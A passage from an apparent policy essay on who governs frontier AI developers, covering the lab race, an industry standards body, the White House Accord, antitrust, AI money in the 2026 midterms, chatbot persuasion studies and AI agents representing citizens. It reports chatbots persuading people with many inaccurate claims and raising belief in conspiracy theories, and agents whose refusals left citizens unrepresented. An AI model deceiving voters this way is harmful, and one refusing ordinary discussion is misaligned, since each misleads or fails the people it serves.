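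Whether they are right depends on how dangerous each executive thinks the race is. Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported Amodei's call in September. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, called such warnings irresponsible. A developer that agrees with Huang would prefer a lead to a joint slowdown. The financial reward for leading is also large, since investors valued Anthropic at roughly $1.75 trillion on its first day of public trading in November.

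The American and Chinese governments face a similar problem, and Landemore and Tang describe the contest between developers as nested inside theirs. American companies and officials argue against binding limits because, they say, China would win. The two governments have agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, a small step towards trust that Amodei welcomed. A hotline can help them respond to an accident, but it cannot show either side how fast the other is developing AI.

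Checking whether a rival is pacing also requires information that is dangerous under the race model. An evaluator could in principle confirm that a developer had kept to an agreed limit without revealing how capable its models were. In practice this is hard. METR, for example, measured the pace of Anthropic's research partly by how fast the company's models were improving.

### Why agreement between rivals creates a new problem

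If developers solved the stag hunt by privately agreeing on common rules, they would weaken the check that competition provides. Customers who disliked a rule would have no better supplier to choose, and employees who objected to it could not move to a leading company with a different one. On a smaller scale, Apple and Google, which compete in smartphones, jointly designed a contact-tracing system during the pandemic, and health agencies that wanted a different design had no other major smartphone platform to turn to.

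An agreement among developers on the pace of AI development would affect how soon patients get new medicines, how long workers have to adjust and how much danger everyone faces. The companies would be making this decision together without authority from any legislature, even if they chose well and most people wanted a slower pace.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a permanent body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, that could make such decisions. The idea grew out of Hassabis's July 2026 proposal for an American organisation that would test the most powerful systems before release. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that the authority would set standards for pre-release tests and incident reports, and certify outside auditors. The companies hope to launch it by early 2027.

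Their model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers under a public regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The companies first wanted federal oversight too, but a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the Trump administration. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* describes the current plan as having no government oversight.

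| | FINRA | Planned AI authority |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A 1938 federal law and registration with the SEC | None announced |
| Who pays? | Member firms | Mostly industry, under Hassabis's proposal |
| Who must approve its rules? | The SEC, usually after public comment | No public body |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension and expulsion from the industry | Not announced |
| Appeals | To the SEC and then a federal court | Not announced |

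The SEC gives FINRA most of its public authority. Congress created the arrangement and can change it, and a broker who thinks FINRA has acted unfairly can appeal to the SEC, whose officials don't work for the industry. Without similar government oversight, the AI authority would be a private association of developers that sets its own rules. It might still be useful, because common tests would make safety claims easier to compare, but three companies that set the testing rules could write them to favor their own products.

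American manufacturers have misused safety standards to block a competing product. In 1980, makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring feared that a fire-safety association would approve plastic pipe in its model code, so they recruited people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which failed. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that the largest maker of the steel pipe could be liable under antitrust law. An authority run by companies that mostly sell closed models could block open-weight models in a similar way, using a safety argument that was partly true.

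### The White House Accord

The federal government has encouraged developers to coordinate but has so far not supervised them. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI). The signed text is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The table is based on the account of its clauses in Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026).

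| Clause | What the companies promise | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Each company develops its own technology safely and resolves problems promptly | Who decides what counts as safe |
| First layer: controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and stop them from hacking other systems | How much risk is acceptable, and when a company must stop |
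| Second layer: internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any faults | How independent the team is from managers |
| Third layer: outside assessor | Work with an independent auditor or evaluator | How the company chooses the assessor, and what the public sees |
| Fourth layer: board committee | Independent directors receive the reports and ensure that the company fixes problems | What happens if the directors do nothing |
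| Regular meetings | The companies jointly update safety standards and best practices | Who else may attend or object |
| Possible legislation | The companies accept that it "may make sense" to codify these steps | When, and in what form |

The accord adds to the state disclosure laws. Its controls apply during training, so they cover models that never leave the company, and its third layer includes an outside assessment that California does not require. The fourth layer also makes it hard for named directors to say that nobody told them about a problem.

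However, all the reports go to people inside the company. Even a director who is independent of the chief executive may owe duties mainly to the company and its shareholders, some of whom would lose money from a delay. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, confirms that the agreement creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves.

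The accord also doesn't limit the pace of development. Developers learn only that their rivals have promised to check their own controls, not whether they will slow down, so the agreement does little to solve the stag hunt. Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta both called it a start. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed the accord as a step towards self-regulation that leaves other questions unanswered. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race itself would reduce the risks.

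### The FTC investigation and antitrust law

One day after the signing, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection and competition law, confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Capelouto and Gold (2026), in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*, reported that the inquiry had begun earlier in the year, also covered METR, and would probably lead to demands for information within weeks.

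The investigation could provide some of what the accord lacks, because the FTC can compel companies to hand over documents and, in some cases, seek penalties. It could also give the accord some legal force, because the FTC has often treated a company's broken public promise as a deceptive practice. A developer that advertised outside audits and then skipped them might face a case even though the promise was voluntary.

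Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), which relays reports by CBS and ABC, describes an inquiry into unfair or deceptive acts and harm to consumers, a narrower subject than the companies' power as a whole. Neither broadcaster mentioned collusion between developers. Including METR in the inquiry could discourage evaluators from working closely with companies, which would be a bad side effect. The FTC does not appear to have announced any findings or charges by early December 2026.

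Developers that agree to slow down together run a serious legal risk, because American law usually forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell. Good intentions may not be a defence. In the 1970s the National Society of Professional Engineers barred its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap work would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978 because it amounted to a claim that competition itself was unreasonable. Developers that agreed to delay better models because racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument.

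In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed that a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous abilities pause some of its work and notify the others, who would pause related work until everyone has suitable safeguards. The scheme could rely on public pressure, a contract between developers, a shared auditor or a law. Alaga and Schuett identify antitrust law as a major obstacle to the voluntary versions. Amodei likewise wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

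Such support could include an antitrust exemption, which would let developers make agreements that competition law might otherwise forbid. Such exemptions have precedents in emergencies. In 2020, for example, the Federal Emergency Management Agency used the Defense Production Act to let competing companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment. The companies had a defence against antitrust claims for what they did under the agreement, and officials were present to supervise.

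In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the large American carmakers of using a joint research programme to delay equipment that would have reduced smog. The companies settled without admitting the charge and accepted a ban on such conduct. An antitrust exemption could protect an agreement among AI developers to postpone expensive safeguards, particularly if nobody outside the industry could read it.

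A narrower exemption would reduce that danger. Congress could allow developers to share incident reports, agree on tests and set a minimum delay after a model fails one, while still forbidding any agreement on prices or customers. It could require an agency to approve and publish each agreement, let smaller companies object, and set a date when the permission expires. Such a law would also give the companies some of the authorisation they lack, since elected representatives would define the task and could withdraw the permission. As of early December 2026, Congress does not appear to have passed any exemption for pacing.

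### Cartel, capture and the developers' reply

In September, Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to the leading companies writing them. He also has an interest in the outcome, because Cohere would benefit if rules stayed light for smaller developers.

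A related charge is capture, in which an industry bends regulation towards its own interests. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that his proposals would all benefit Anthropic, because the government would make rivals adopt testing and audits that Anthropic already has. OpenAI has also tried to shape the law. In June 2026, it published a complete blueprint for federal regulation while Congress and the White House were still looking for an approach, according to Khan's (2026) commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology. Rival developers' political spending gives them another way to influence who writes the rules.

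The developers can reasonably reply that somebody has to write technical standards and that few people outside the companies have tested the strongest models. Hassabis argued that the industry should provide most of the money for a testing body because such a body needs expensive experts and huge amounts of computing power. The companies also asked for federal oversight before they planned to proceed alone, which a group seeking a private cartel would be unlikely to do. Some public bodies also prefer cooperation. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute offered its expertise to an industry-wide effort on best practice in October and said that it was not seeking to mandate requirements.

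This reply justifies giving developers a large part in drafting standards, and even in paying for them, but not the final decision. Stockbrokers know their business better than the SEC does, and they pay for FINRA, but FINRA's rules still need the SEC's approval.

The developers' behavior since October does not look like that of a successful cartel restricting output. OpenAI and Google have released new flagship models, Anthropic has released stronger versions of Claude, and Amazon is competing with a much cheaper open-weight model. These releases also suggest that September's statements have not slowed the race, although OpenAI says its stricter safety requirements are delaying some products.

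The new standards body does not appear to have launched by early December 2026, and the accord has not become law. In November Amodei outlined federal legislation that would include audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself and slower development at the frontier. Developers that obeyed such a law would not need an antitrust exemption, because Congress, rather than the companies, would have set the limit. The law would also answer much of Gomez's objection if Cohere and the public had as much chance to influence the text as Anthropic did. Trump continues to oppose federal legislation, and Duball describes Congress as at an impasse.

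## AI in politics: company influence and the use of AI systems

Congress did not agree on a federal AI law in 2026, and in November voters elected many of the people who will decide on the next attempt. AI developers, their executives and their investors spent tens of millions of dollars on those races. AI systems have also begun to influence politics directly. Chatbots can change voters' opinions, and researchers have built models that mediate between citizens or represent them. Rules on political donations don't address persuasive chatbots, so the two kinds of influence need different checks.

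### Money in the 2026 midterms

Most of the election money went through super PACs, political committees that may accept unlimited donations if they spend independently of candidates. The two dominant networks were Leading the Future and Public First. Koltai (2026) reports in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* that Leading the Future had received $125 million from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the firm's founders. Public First's largest known donor is Anthropic, which gave $20 million in February to the network's nonprofit, Public First Action. Anthropic (2026) announced a second $20 million in July. Amodei gave $1 million of his own money to the network.

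| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation, and one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Committee for Democrats | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy |
| Committee for Republicans | American Mission | Defending Our Values |
| New York primary | More than $8.1 million against Alex Bores | About $15 million for Bores |
| Competitive general-election races | Lost all three it entered | Its Democrats won; its Republicans mostly lost |

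The New York race was the most expensive. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, counted $21.3 million in spending on it by the two networks, about 42% of what they spent on all the primaries. Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, finished second in the June Democratic primary for the 12th congressional district. Stan (2026) notes in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, so the result does not show that voters rejected AI regulation.

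The networks then became more cautious. By late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future put most of its general-election money into safe seats, which produced wins without changing any outcome. The cryptocurrency industry had used the same tactic. Its main network claimed a success rate of about 92% in 2026, but *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that it had won only 10 of the 18 competitive races.

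Leading the Future's three losses were in the South Carolina Senate race and in House races in Montana and North Carolina, according to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026). Public First's winners included Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that night, and Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from the effect of the Democratic wave. Public First's network had much more success with Democrats than with Republicans, which suggests that party mattered more than money.

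In an exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, though more named other factors, such as corruption and the cost of living. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) says it is unclear how much AI affected the congressional results.

Political spending may have influenced legislators even where it failed to win elections. White argues that the cryptocurrency network's power in Congress came largely from legislators' fear of it, and the AI networks could benefit in the same way. A state legislator who watched Leading the Future spend $8.1 million against Bores may decide not to sponsor an AI bill, and that decision would not appear in any election result or spending report. The November losses probably weakened the threat, but Leading the Future still has more than $20 million and says it is preparing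 for 2028.

Voters had a more direct say over data centres, and voted against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states. Such a vote comes closer to authorisation than anything that applies to AI models, because local residents can refuse a data centre but have no vote on the release of the models that run in it.

### What campaign-finance reports show

Super PACs must name their donors and itemise their spending in reports to the Federal Election Commission, so anyone can learn that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave Leading the Future $25 million. This publicity may have had some effect. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that by 1 October Brockman had told OpenAI's staff that he had no plans to give another $25 million and called the matter "so much of a distraction". Later that month Sam Altman said that AI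 money in politics was clearly not working.

Even the published spending totals are hard to use because they disagree. Totals for the money supporting Darline Graham, the losing Republican in South Carolina, range from $3.2 million to $4.8 million, partly because trackers stopped counting on different dates and grouped committees differently. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) gives nearly $4.1 million, and *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) gives $4.5 million. For all congressional races, one tracker counts $72.3 million in AI spending and another counts $79 million. The committees' reports on the last weeks of the campaign were due on 3 December, so these totals may still change.

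The larger gap is that Public First Action, as a "social welfare" nonprofit, does not have to disclose its donors. It said in June that it had raised more than $80 million, and Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported that Anthropic had by then given only the first $20 million. More than $60 million therefore came from other donors. The group's network campaigns for transparency from AI developers but has a weaker duty than its rival to disclose its own donors.

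Anthropic states that neither of its gifts may be used to influence the election of any candidate. In February, however, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) described the recipient, Public First Action, as a group that backs candidates who favor AI safety. Both accounts can be accurate. Public First Action passed about $24 million to its three super PACs, and it had more than enough money from other donors to cover that amount without using Anthropic's. But if Anthropic pays for the group's public education, the group can spend more of its other donations on elections, so restricting how staff spend Anthropic's money has little effect on the election spending the gift makes possible.

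Donors can also hide what a committee does with its money. According to Sledge's analysis, relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and a watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules. The network did not respond to Sledge's request for comment.

Koltai examined more than 300 online video campaigns and found that many never mention AI. Leading the Future funded one advertisement in Utah that praised a Democrat for fighting Donald Trump's movement and another in Texas that called a Republican a "MAGA warrior". Voters could learn who sponsored either message but would not guess from the advertisement that the sponsor cared about AI regulation.

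Lobbying reports disclose less than election reports do. Companies that lobby Congress must file every quarter, listing what they spent, the bills or subjects they discussed and the government bodies they contacted. OpenAI reported spending $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024. Companies do not have to disclose which legislators their lobbyists met or what changes they wanted, so a reader can see that OpenAI lobbied on a bill but not whether it tried to strengthen or weaken it.

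Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) argues that better reporting would not be enough. AI companies and their leaders gave over $180 million to super PACs and nonprofits before the midterms. The Center, which campaigns for limits on political money, wants to overturn the legal framework that permits unlimited spending. Since *Citizens United* in 2010, the Supreme Court has treated independent political spending by companies as protected speech. Defenders of this framework can add that developers know the subject and that voters are free to ignore them, as many did in November. These are good reasons to let companies speak, but weaker reasons to let one donor spend thousands of times more on political speech than a job applicant whom an AI system has rejected.

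Competition between developers provides some check, because each network can answer the other's advertisements and has an incentive to expose its donors. But both are largely industry networks, and their rivalry increased total industry spending in the New York primary. Competition is also a check only where the companies disagree. Groups with other backers, including teachers' unions and some AI workers, provided some of the opposition that the companies did not. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together spent far less, and all 11 candidates they targeted in the general election lost, though most were Republicans in a bad year for their party.

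### Amodei's proposals for Congress

Developers also try to influence legislation by proposing it. On 30 November 2026, Amodei published an outline of a federal law with five elements. It would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. It would also slow development at the frontier and set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors with little human involvement. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had already taken first steps towards following this framework voluntarily.

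Publishing such a proposal helps legislators in one respect, because lobbyists usually make the same case in private. Anyone can now compare Anthropic's conduct with the essay and ask why the company does not already follow a rule it favours. Some of the proposals would also cost Anthropic money. In its July statement, the company went further and said that governments should be able to slow or block the deployment of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophic harm. No American state has given its officials that power, and a developer's request for it weakens the claim that such rules would be unworkable.

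However, the essay mainly reveals what Anthropic wants. It also narrows the options, because Amodei rejects stopping or pausing AI development as "infeasible and undesirable". A legislator who started from this outline would discuss how fast the frontier should advance, although some voters want it to stop. Speed limits would restrain Anthropic, but they would also make it harder for a rival to overtake the company.

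To set the proposed speed limits, Congress would need companies to disclose how much AI is already accelerating their research. METR's published study of this at Anthropic is heavily redacted. A committee that took the proposal seriously could ask for the missing information in a closed session, and Anthropic's response would be better evidence of its commitment than another essay.

Anthropic's donations to Public First Action, which it describes as a way to "raise the salience" of AI policy, make the proposal harder to judge. If constituents then ask a senator for stronger rules, their requests may reflect independent concern, the effect of Anthropic's donations, or both. Congress should therefore not count the resulting public concern as separate evidence for the proposal, though the proposal may still be right. So far the influence looks limited, since *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress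 to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

### How well chatbots persuade voters

AI developers can influence voters through advertisements funded by their donations and through models that argue with voters individually. The largest study of persuasion by such models, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, appeared in *Science* in December 2025. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 British adults discuss political issues (707 in all) with one of 19 language models, which argued for a set position. They measured participants' agreement with that position on a scale from 0 to 100 and compared it with the agreement of people who had no such conversation.

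Larger models were more persuasive, but how a model was trained and instructed mattered more. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its persuasiveness by up to 51%, and the instructions it received increased it by up to 27%. Tailoring arguments to facts about the participant added less than one point. The most persuasive combination moved people by about 16 points on average, and by 26 points if they had disagreed at the start.

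The models persuaded people mainly by supplying a lot of information, and were most persuasive when they made many factual claims. The settings that produced more claims also tended to make them less accurate. In the most persuasive combination of settings, about 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with roughly a fifth across the whole study.

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in *Nature* the same month, Hause Lin and colleagues tested whether a chatbot could change voters' views of candidates in real elections. The chatbot argued for one of the leading candidates, and participants rated the candidates on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation.

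| Election | Participants | Shift towards the chatbot's candidate among that candidate's opponents |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | About 2,300 | 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris; 1.5 points towards Donald Trump |
| Canada, 2025 | About 1,500 | About 10 points |
| Poland, 2025 | About 2,100 | About 10 points |

The shift towards Harris was roughly four times the measured effect of video advertisements in earlier American campaigns. Here too the chatbots relied on facts and evidence, and they became less persuasive when the researchers barred them from doing so. In all three countries, chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-wing ones, though nobody had told either group to lie.

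Changing voters' minds with accurate arguments is consistent with democracy, since campaigns exist to persuade. The danger comes from fluent false claims that a voter cannot check during the conversation. In a 2026 follow-up study on conspiracy theories, Thomas Costello and colleagues asked 2,724 Americans to talk with GPT-4o about a theory they were unsure of. The model increased belief in the theory about as effectively as it reduced it, and OpenAI's ordinary safeguards made little difference. Instructing the model to use only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting the theories.

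Paid participants agreed to talk to a chatbot, but most voters may not do that for a campaign. In a 2025 study, Zhongren Chen and colleagues estimated that persuading one voter with a chatbot would cost $48 to $74, including the cost of finding willing listeners, compared with about $100 for traditional methods. They also found that campaigns could expand the traditional methods much more easily. A shift of four points on a rating scale also doesn't mean that 4% of voters switch sides, and rival campaigns with similar chatbots might cancel out much of each other's effect.

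### AI that mediates between citizens

Language models' skill with arguments can also help people find common ground. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a system called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Members of a small group each write an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafts several possible group statements, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The system combines the predicted rankings and shows the group the top-ranked statement. Members then criticise it, and the system produces a revised statement.

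More than 5,700 people in Britain took part across the experiments. They preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. The revised statements gave weight to minority criticisms. But 56% is a modest advantage, and the human mediators were participants with some incentive to do well, not professional facilitators. Group members exchanged text through the machine without speaking to one another, so they had less chance to build the mutual trust that an assembly can create over several weekends.

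Agreement on a statement may also be easier to get than agreement on a decision. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), by researchers from the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, describes a later system that used AI agents in place of people. In 1,000 simulated discussions about how to govern swarms of AI agents, every group agreed at the earliest opportunity. The agents disagreed only when the researchers gave them a fixed budget to divide among four priorities. A public body that used an AI mediator would have to ask participants to make hard choices, or it might receive a text that everyone can accept because it settles very little.

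### Agents that speak for citizens

Few people have time to join a discussion about every rule. Anthis and colleagues propose that an AI agent could interview a person once and then argue for that person's views in many discussions. They suggest that agents might also take part in discussions involving confidential information that a company or government cannot share with the public.

To measure an agent's influence, the researchers compared its principal's preferred budget with the group's final one. Suppose Maria, a principal, wants to give 40% of a privacy budget to consent to data use, 30% to limits on government surveillance, 20% to data minimisation and 10% to personal ownership of data. The group settles on 25% for each. The differences between the two budgets add up to 40 points. Half of that is 20, so the group's budget is 80% similar to Maria's.

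In 5,947 simulated discussions, people got closer to their preferred budget if they told their agents to write longer messages, cooperate less or state their preferences in numbers. Agents that spoke later had more influence. Agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those on any of the other four models, and agents on Mistral Large had less. If such agents took part in real decisions, citizens with equal rights could have unequal influence because they used different companies' products. Another 53 discussions failed because models refused to talk about biological research, so a developer's refusal rules could leave a citizen unrepresented on an entire subject.

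Anthis and colleagues then tested the idea on 746 Americans. Each tried three ways of setting a budget: discussing it directly with four AI agents, having an agent speak for them, and giving their views to a single AI model that decided alone. Average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 for direct discussion, 6.9 for the agent and 6.1 for the single model. On these ratings, using an agent closed about half the gap between the single model and direct discussion. The researchers report 68%, but that figure comes from a separate questionnaire.

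Participants rated the agents about as fair as direct discussion. Most thought their agent represented them accurately, although one felt theirs had been "steamrolled". Four in five were at least moderately worried about people manipulating the system. None of the three methods let participants talk to other humans, so the study cannot show how agents compare with a citizens' assembly. Participants split evenly when asked to imagine choosing between the two.

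If agents handled secret information, Maria could not read the evidence her agent saw, so she could not tell whether it had argued well or whether the evidence would have changed her mind. She would have to trust the agent's conclusions, much as readers of METR's redacted reviews have to trust METR.

### Whose values do the models have?

An agent or mediator can represent people poorly even if nobody tries to manipulate it. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Shibani Santurkar and colleagues, 2023) compared language models' answers to American opinion polls with those of 60 demographic groups. The models differed from the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans differed on climate change. Training on human feedback moved some models towards the views of liberal, educated and wealthy people. Older Americans and widows were among the groups the models represented worst.

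Newer models still give a narrow range of responses. In a 2025 study, Lily Hong Zhang and colleagues asked about 15,000 people in five countries, including Brazil and India, which kinds of response they preferred. Their preferences varied much more than the responses of 21 leading models. This matters more when a model summarises what a country wants than when it checks spelling, because the summary may leave out an unusual view before any official reads it.

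Giving each citizen a separate agent might not solve this, because agents that share a model also share its tendencies. Anthis and colleagues cite research in which agents assigned different political positions drifted towards the model's default positions during a debate. Citizens' agents could therefore start with different opinions and converge for reasons unrelated to the arguments. Using models from several developers would reduce this risk but bring back the differences in influence between products.

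People do not necessarily need a model that agrees with them. A model that mediates should treat both sides fairly, and one that copied the average opinion could still neglect a minority. A model that stands in for someone should meet a stricter standard by keeping that person's position unless the person would have been persuaded to change it. Researchers have not yet shown that agents can tell when someone would have been persuaded.

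### Do people accept AI in political decisions?

*Artificial intelligence for political decision-making in the European Union*, by Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich (2020), reports an early experiment on this. Each of the 572 participants considered one of three ways of setting the EU's budget: by politicians alone, by politicians and an AI system together, or by the AI system alone. They then rated the input, throughput and output legitimacy of the decision.

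| | Input | Throughput | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politicians alone | Highest | No difference from politicians with AI | No difference from politicians with AI |
| Politicians with AI | Lower than politicians alone | No difference from politicians alone | No difference from politicians alone |
| AI alone | Low | Lowest | Lowest |

Adding AI therefore did not make the process seem less fair or its results seem worse, but participants did feel that citizens had less of a say. Removing the politicians reduced perceived legitimacy in every respect. The experiment measured only perceived legitimacy, based on reactions to a description at a time when few people had used a capable chatbot.

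Later studies found similar results. Across three studies published in 2024, Tessa Haesevoets and colleagues found that people in Britain would give AI considerably less weight in public decisions than they would give human decision-makers. In a 2025 experiment, Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch described plans for a public deliberation to 1,850 people in Germany. Those who read that AI would facilitate it were less willing to take part and expected a worse discussion. But people who had used the Habermas Machine tended to prefer its statements, so some of the reluctance may fade with experience. The reluctance could also mean that AI-run consultations mostly attract people who already like AI. In the study by Anthis and colleagues, people with positive attitudes to AI were more satisfied with all three methods.

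Simple polls can show more support for AI in politics. In a 2021 survey by IE University in Spain, 51% of Europeans supported replacing some members of their national parliament with an algorithm. Dissatisfaction with politicians may explain much of that answer, because respondents didn't have to consider who would program the algorithm or how voters could remove it. In 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella as a minister for public procurement but kept legal responsibility for it himself. That arrangement is closer to the mixed version in Starke and Lünich's experiment than the title of minister suggests.

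### Which checks apply to political uses of AI?

The American state disclosure laws do not cover most of these uses. Using false claims to change millions of votes would not in itself count as a catastrophic risk under them. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under its safety framework and said it would address it through its usage rules. The EU is stricter. Its Code of Practice includes harmful manipulation among the risks that developers of the most capable models must assess, and the AI Act treats systems as high-risk if they are meant to influence how people vote.

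Telling voters that AI wrote a message protects them less than it appears to. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed about 1,600 Americans AI-written policy arguments with different labels for the author. Most people believed the labels, but the arguments were just as persuasive whatever the label said. Disclosure would help more if it gave researchers access to a political chatbot's instructions and a sample of its conversations, so they could check its claims. Voters see only their own conversations with the chatbot, so they can't know whether it told others something different.

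Public participation can set useful rules for political content, but a consultation can easily focus on the wrong one. OpenAI and the participants in its consultation disagreed about tailored political messages, although tailoring added little to persuasion in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. A rule about accuracy might do more, and a citizens' assembly that had seen the evidence could decide what risk of inaccuracy should require an operator to withdraw a political chatbot. Participants could also demand the right to read discussions in which AI agents represented them and correct what their agents said. It is harder to settle whether people can authorise AI systems that have already shaped their opinions.

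Competition does little to help a voter who uses a campaign's online chatbot without knowing which model it runs on. It can also make campaigns' use of AI harder to control. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a small open-weight model for persuasion and found it about as persuasive as GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's leading models at the time. A campaign that dislikes one developer's political rules can therefore switch to a model without such rules.

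## Do these mechanisms confer a right to rule or only limit power?

A developer can affect an election by deciding how its chatbot discusses the candidates. Suppose a chatbot has been comparing the candidates' published plans when users ask which candidate would do more for renters. Three months before a national vote, its developer changes it to decline the question and link to the official voter guide. The developer had found mistakes in the comparisons, so the change may be sensible. But tenants lose a convenient source, and a little-known candidate with a good housing plan loses readers, even if that candidate has never used the chatbot.

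Disclosure, public input and competition can each limit what a frontier AI developer does, but scholars disagree about whether they can also give it a right to decide. Some hold that only a public body can authorise its decisions, while others think openness and real benefits can be enough where full democratic control is not feasible. Sceptics doubt that most decisions about AI need the public's approval. Critics of corporate procedure fear that weak checks help companies gain acceptance they have not earned.

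### Who may call a developer to account?

*Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (Grant and Keohane, 2004) describes two models of accountability. In the participation model, the people affected by power-holders' actions judge how they use their power. In the delegation model, the people who entrusted them with that power judge them. An elected government answers to much the same people under both models, because voters choose it and also live under its laws.

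Under the delegation model, the World Bank should answer to the governments that created and fund it. Grant and Keohane say its chief economist, Joseph Stiglitz, had to resign after antagonising the US government, which is how accountability should work under this model. Under the participation model, the Bank should instead answer to the poor people its policies affect.

A developer fits the delegation model badly. Shareholders entrusted it with money, so they can object if the new election rule drives customers away, but they have little reason to object to conduct that benefits the firm at outsiders' expense. No legislature gave the developer the job of informing voters. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI says its primary fiduciary duty is to humanity. This is the language of a trustee, who uses discretion on behalf of others within the terms of an office. But OpenAI wrote those terms itself,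 and humanity has no way to remove it.

Under the participation model, tenants, candidates and other voters all have a claim to judge the change, but it is hard to decide who else does. Grant and Keohane point out that if being affected were enough, anyone who buys petrol could join the deliberations of OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation. In a national election, the country's voters already form a public with its own institutions, but the risk of a catastrophe affects everyone, and there is no world electorate. Limiting participation to a country's voters may also exclude the people who usually supervise the company. If the election is in Kenya and the developer is in San Francisco, neither California's legislature nor the company's American customers can speak for Kenya's voters.

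### Only a public body can authorise the decision

In *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies*, the political theorists Erman and Furendal (2024) start from the premise that anyone who decides on behalf of others needs their authorisation, either directly through an election or indirectly from a body that voters have authorised. Technology companies have neither. Openness, consultation and competition change how a company uses its power but do not supply this authorisation. A company therefore cannot be what they call a "democratic agent". It can at most be an "agent of democracy", which strengthens values such as transparency and accountability.

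On this view, even a developer that passed on citizens' concerns faithfully would lack the right source of authority. Abiri reaches a similar conclusion about the rules that models follow, which no political community wrote, though his claim is about what publics will recognise as rightful. He cites the legal scholar Rory Van Loo, who found the same limit in companies that settle customers' disputes through court-like procedures, since fairer hearings do not make a company's authority derive from the consent of the people it governs.

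The argument does not permanently exclude private bodies, since public institutions can give them a mandate. Under the Geneva Conventions, for example, states gave the International Committee of the Red Cross a mandate to monitor humanitarian law. Erman and Furendal expect organisations with moral authority, and perhaps those with expertise, to receive such mandates more readily than companies whose influence comes from the market. A legislature could give METR such a mandate, for instance.

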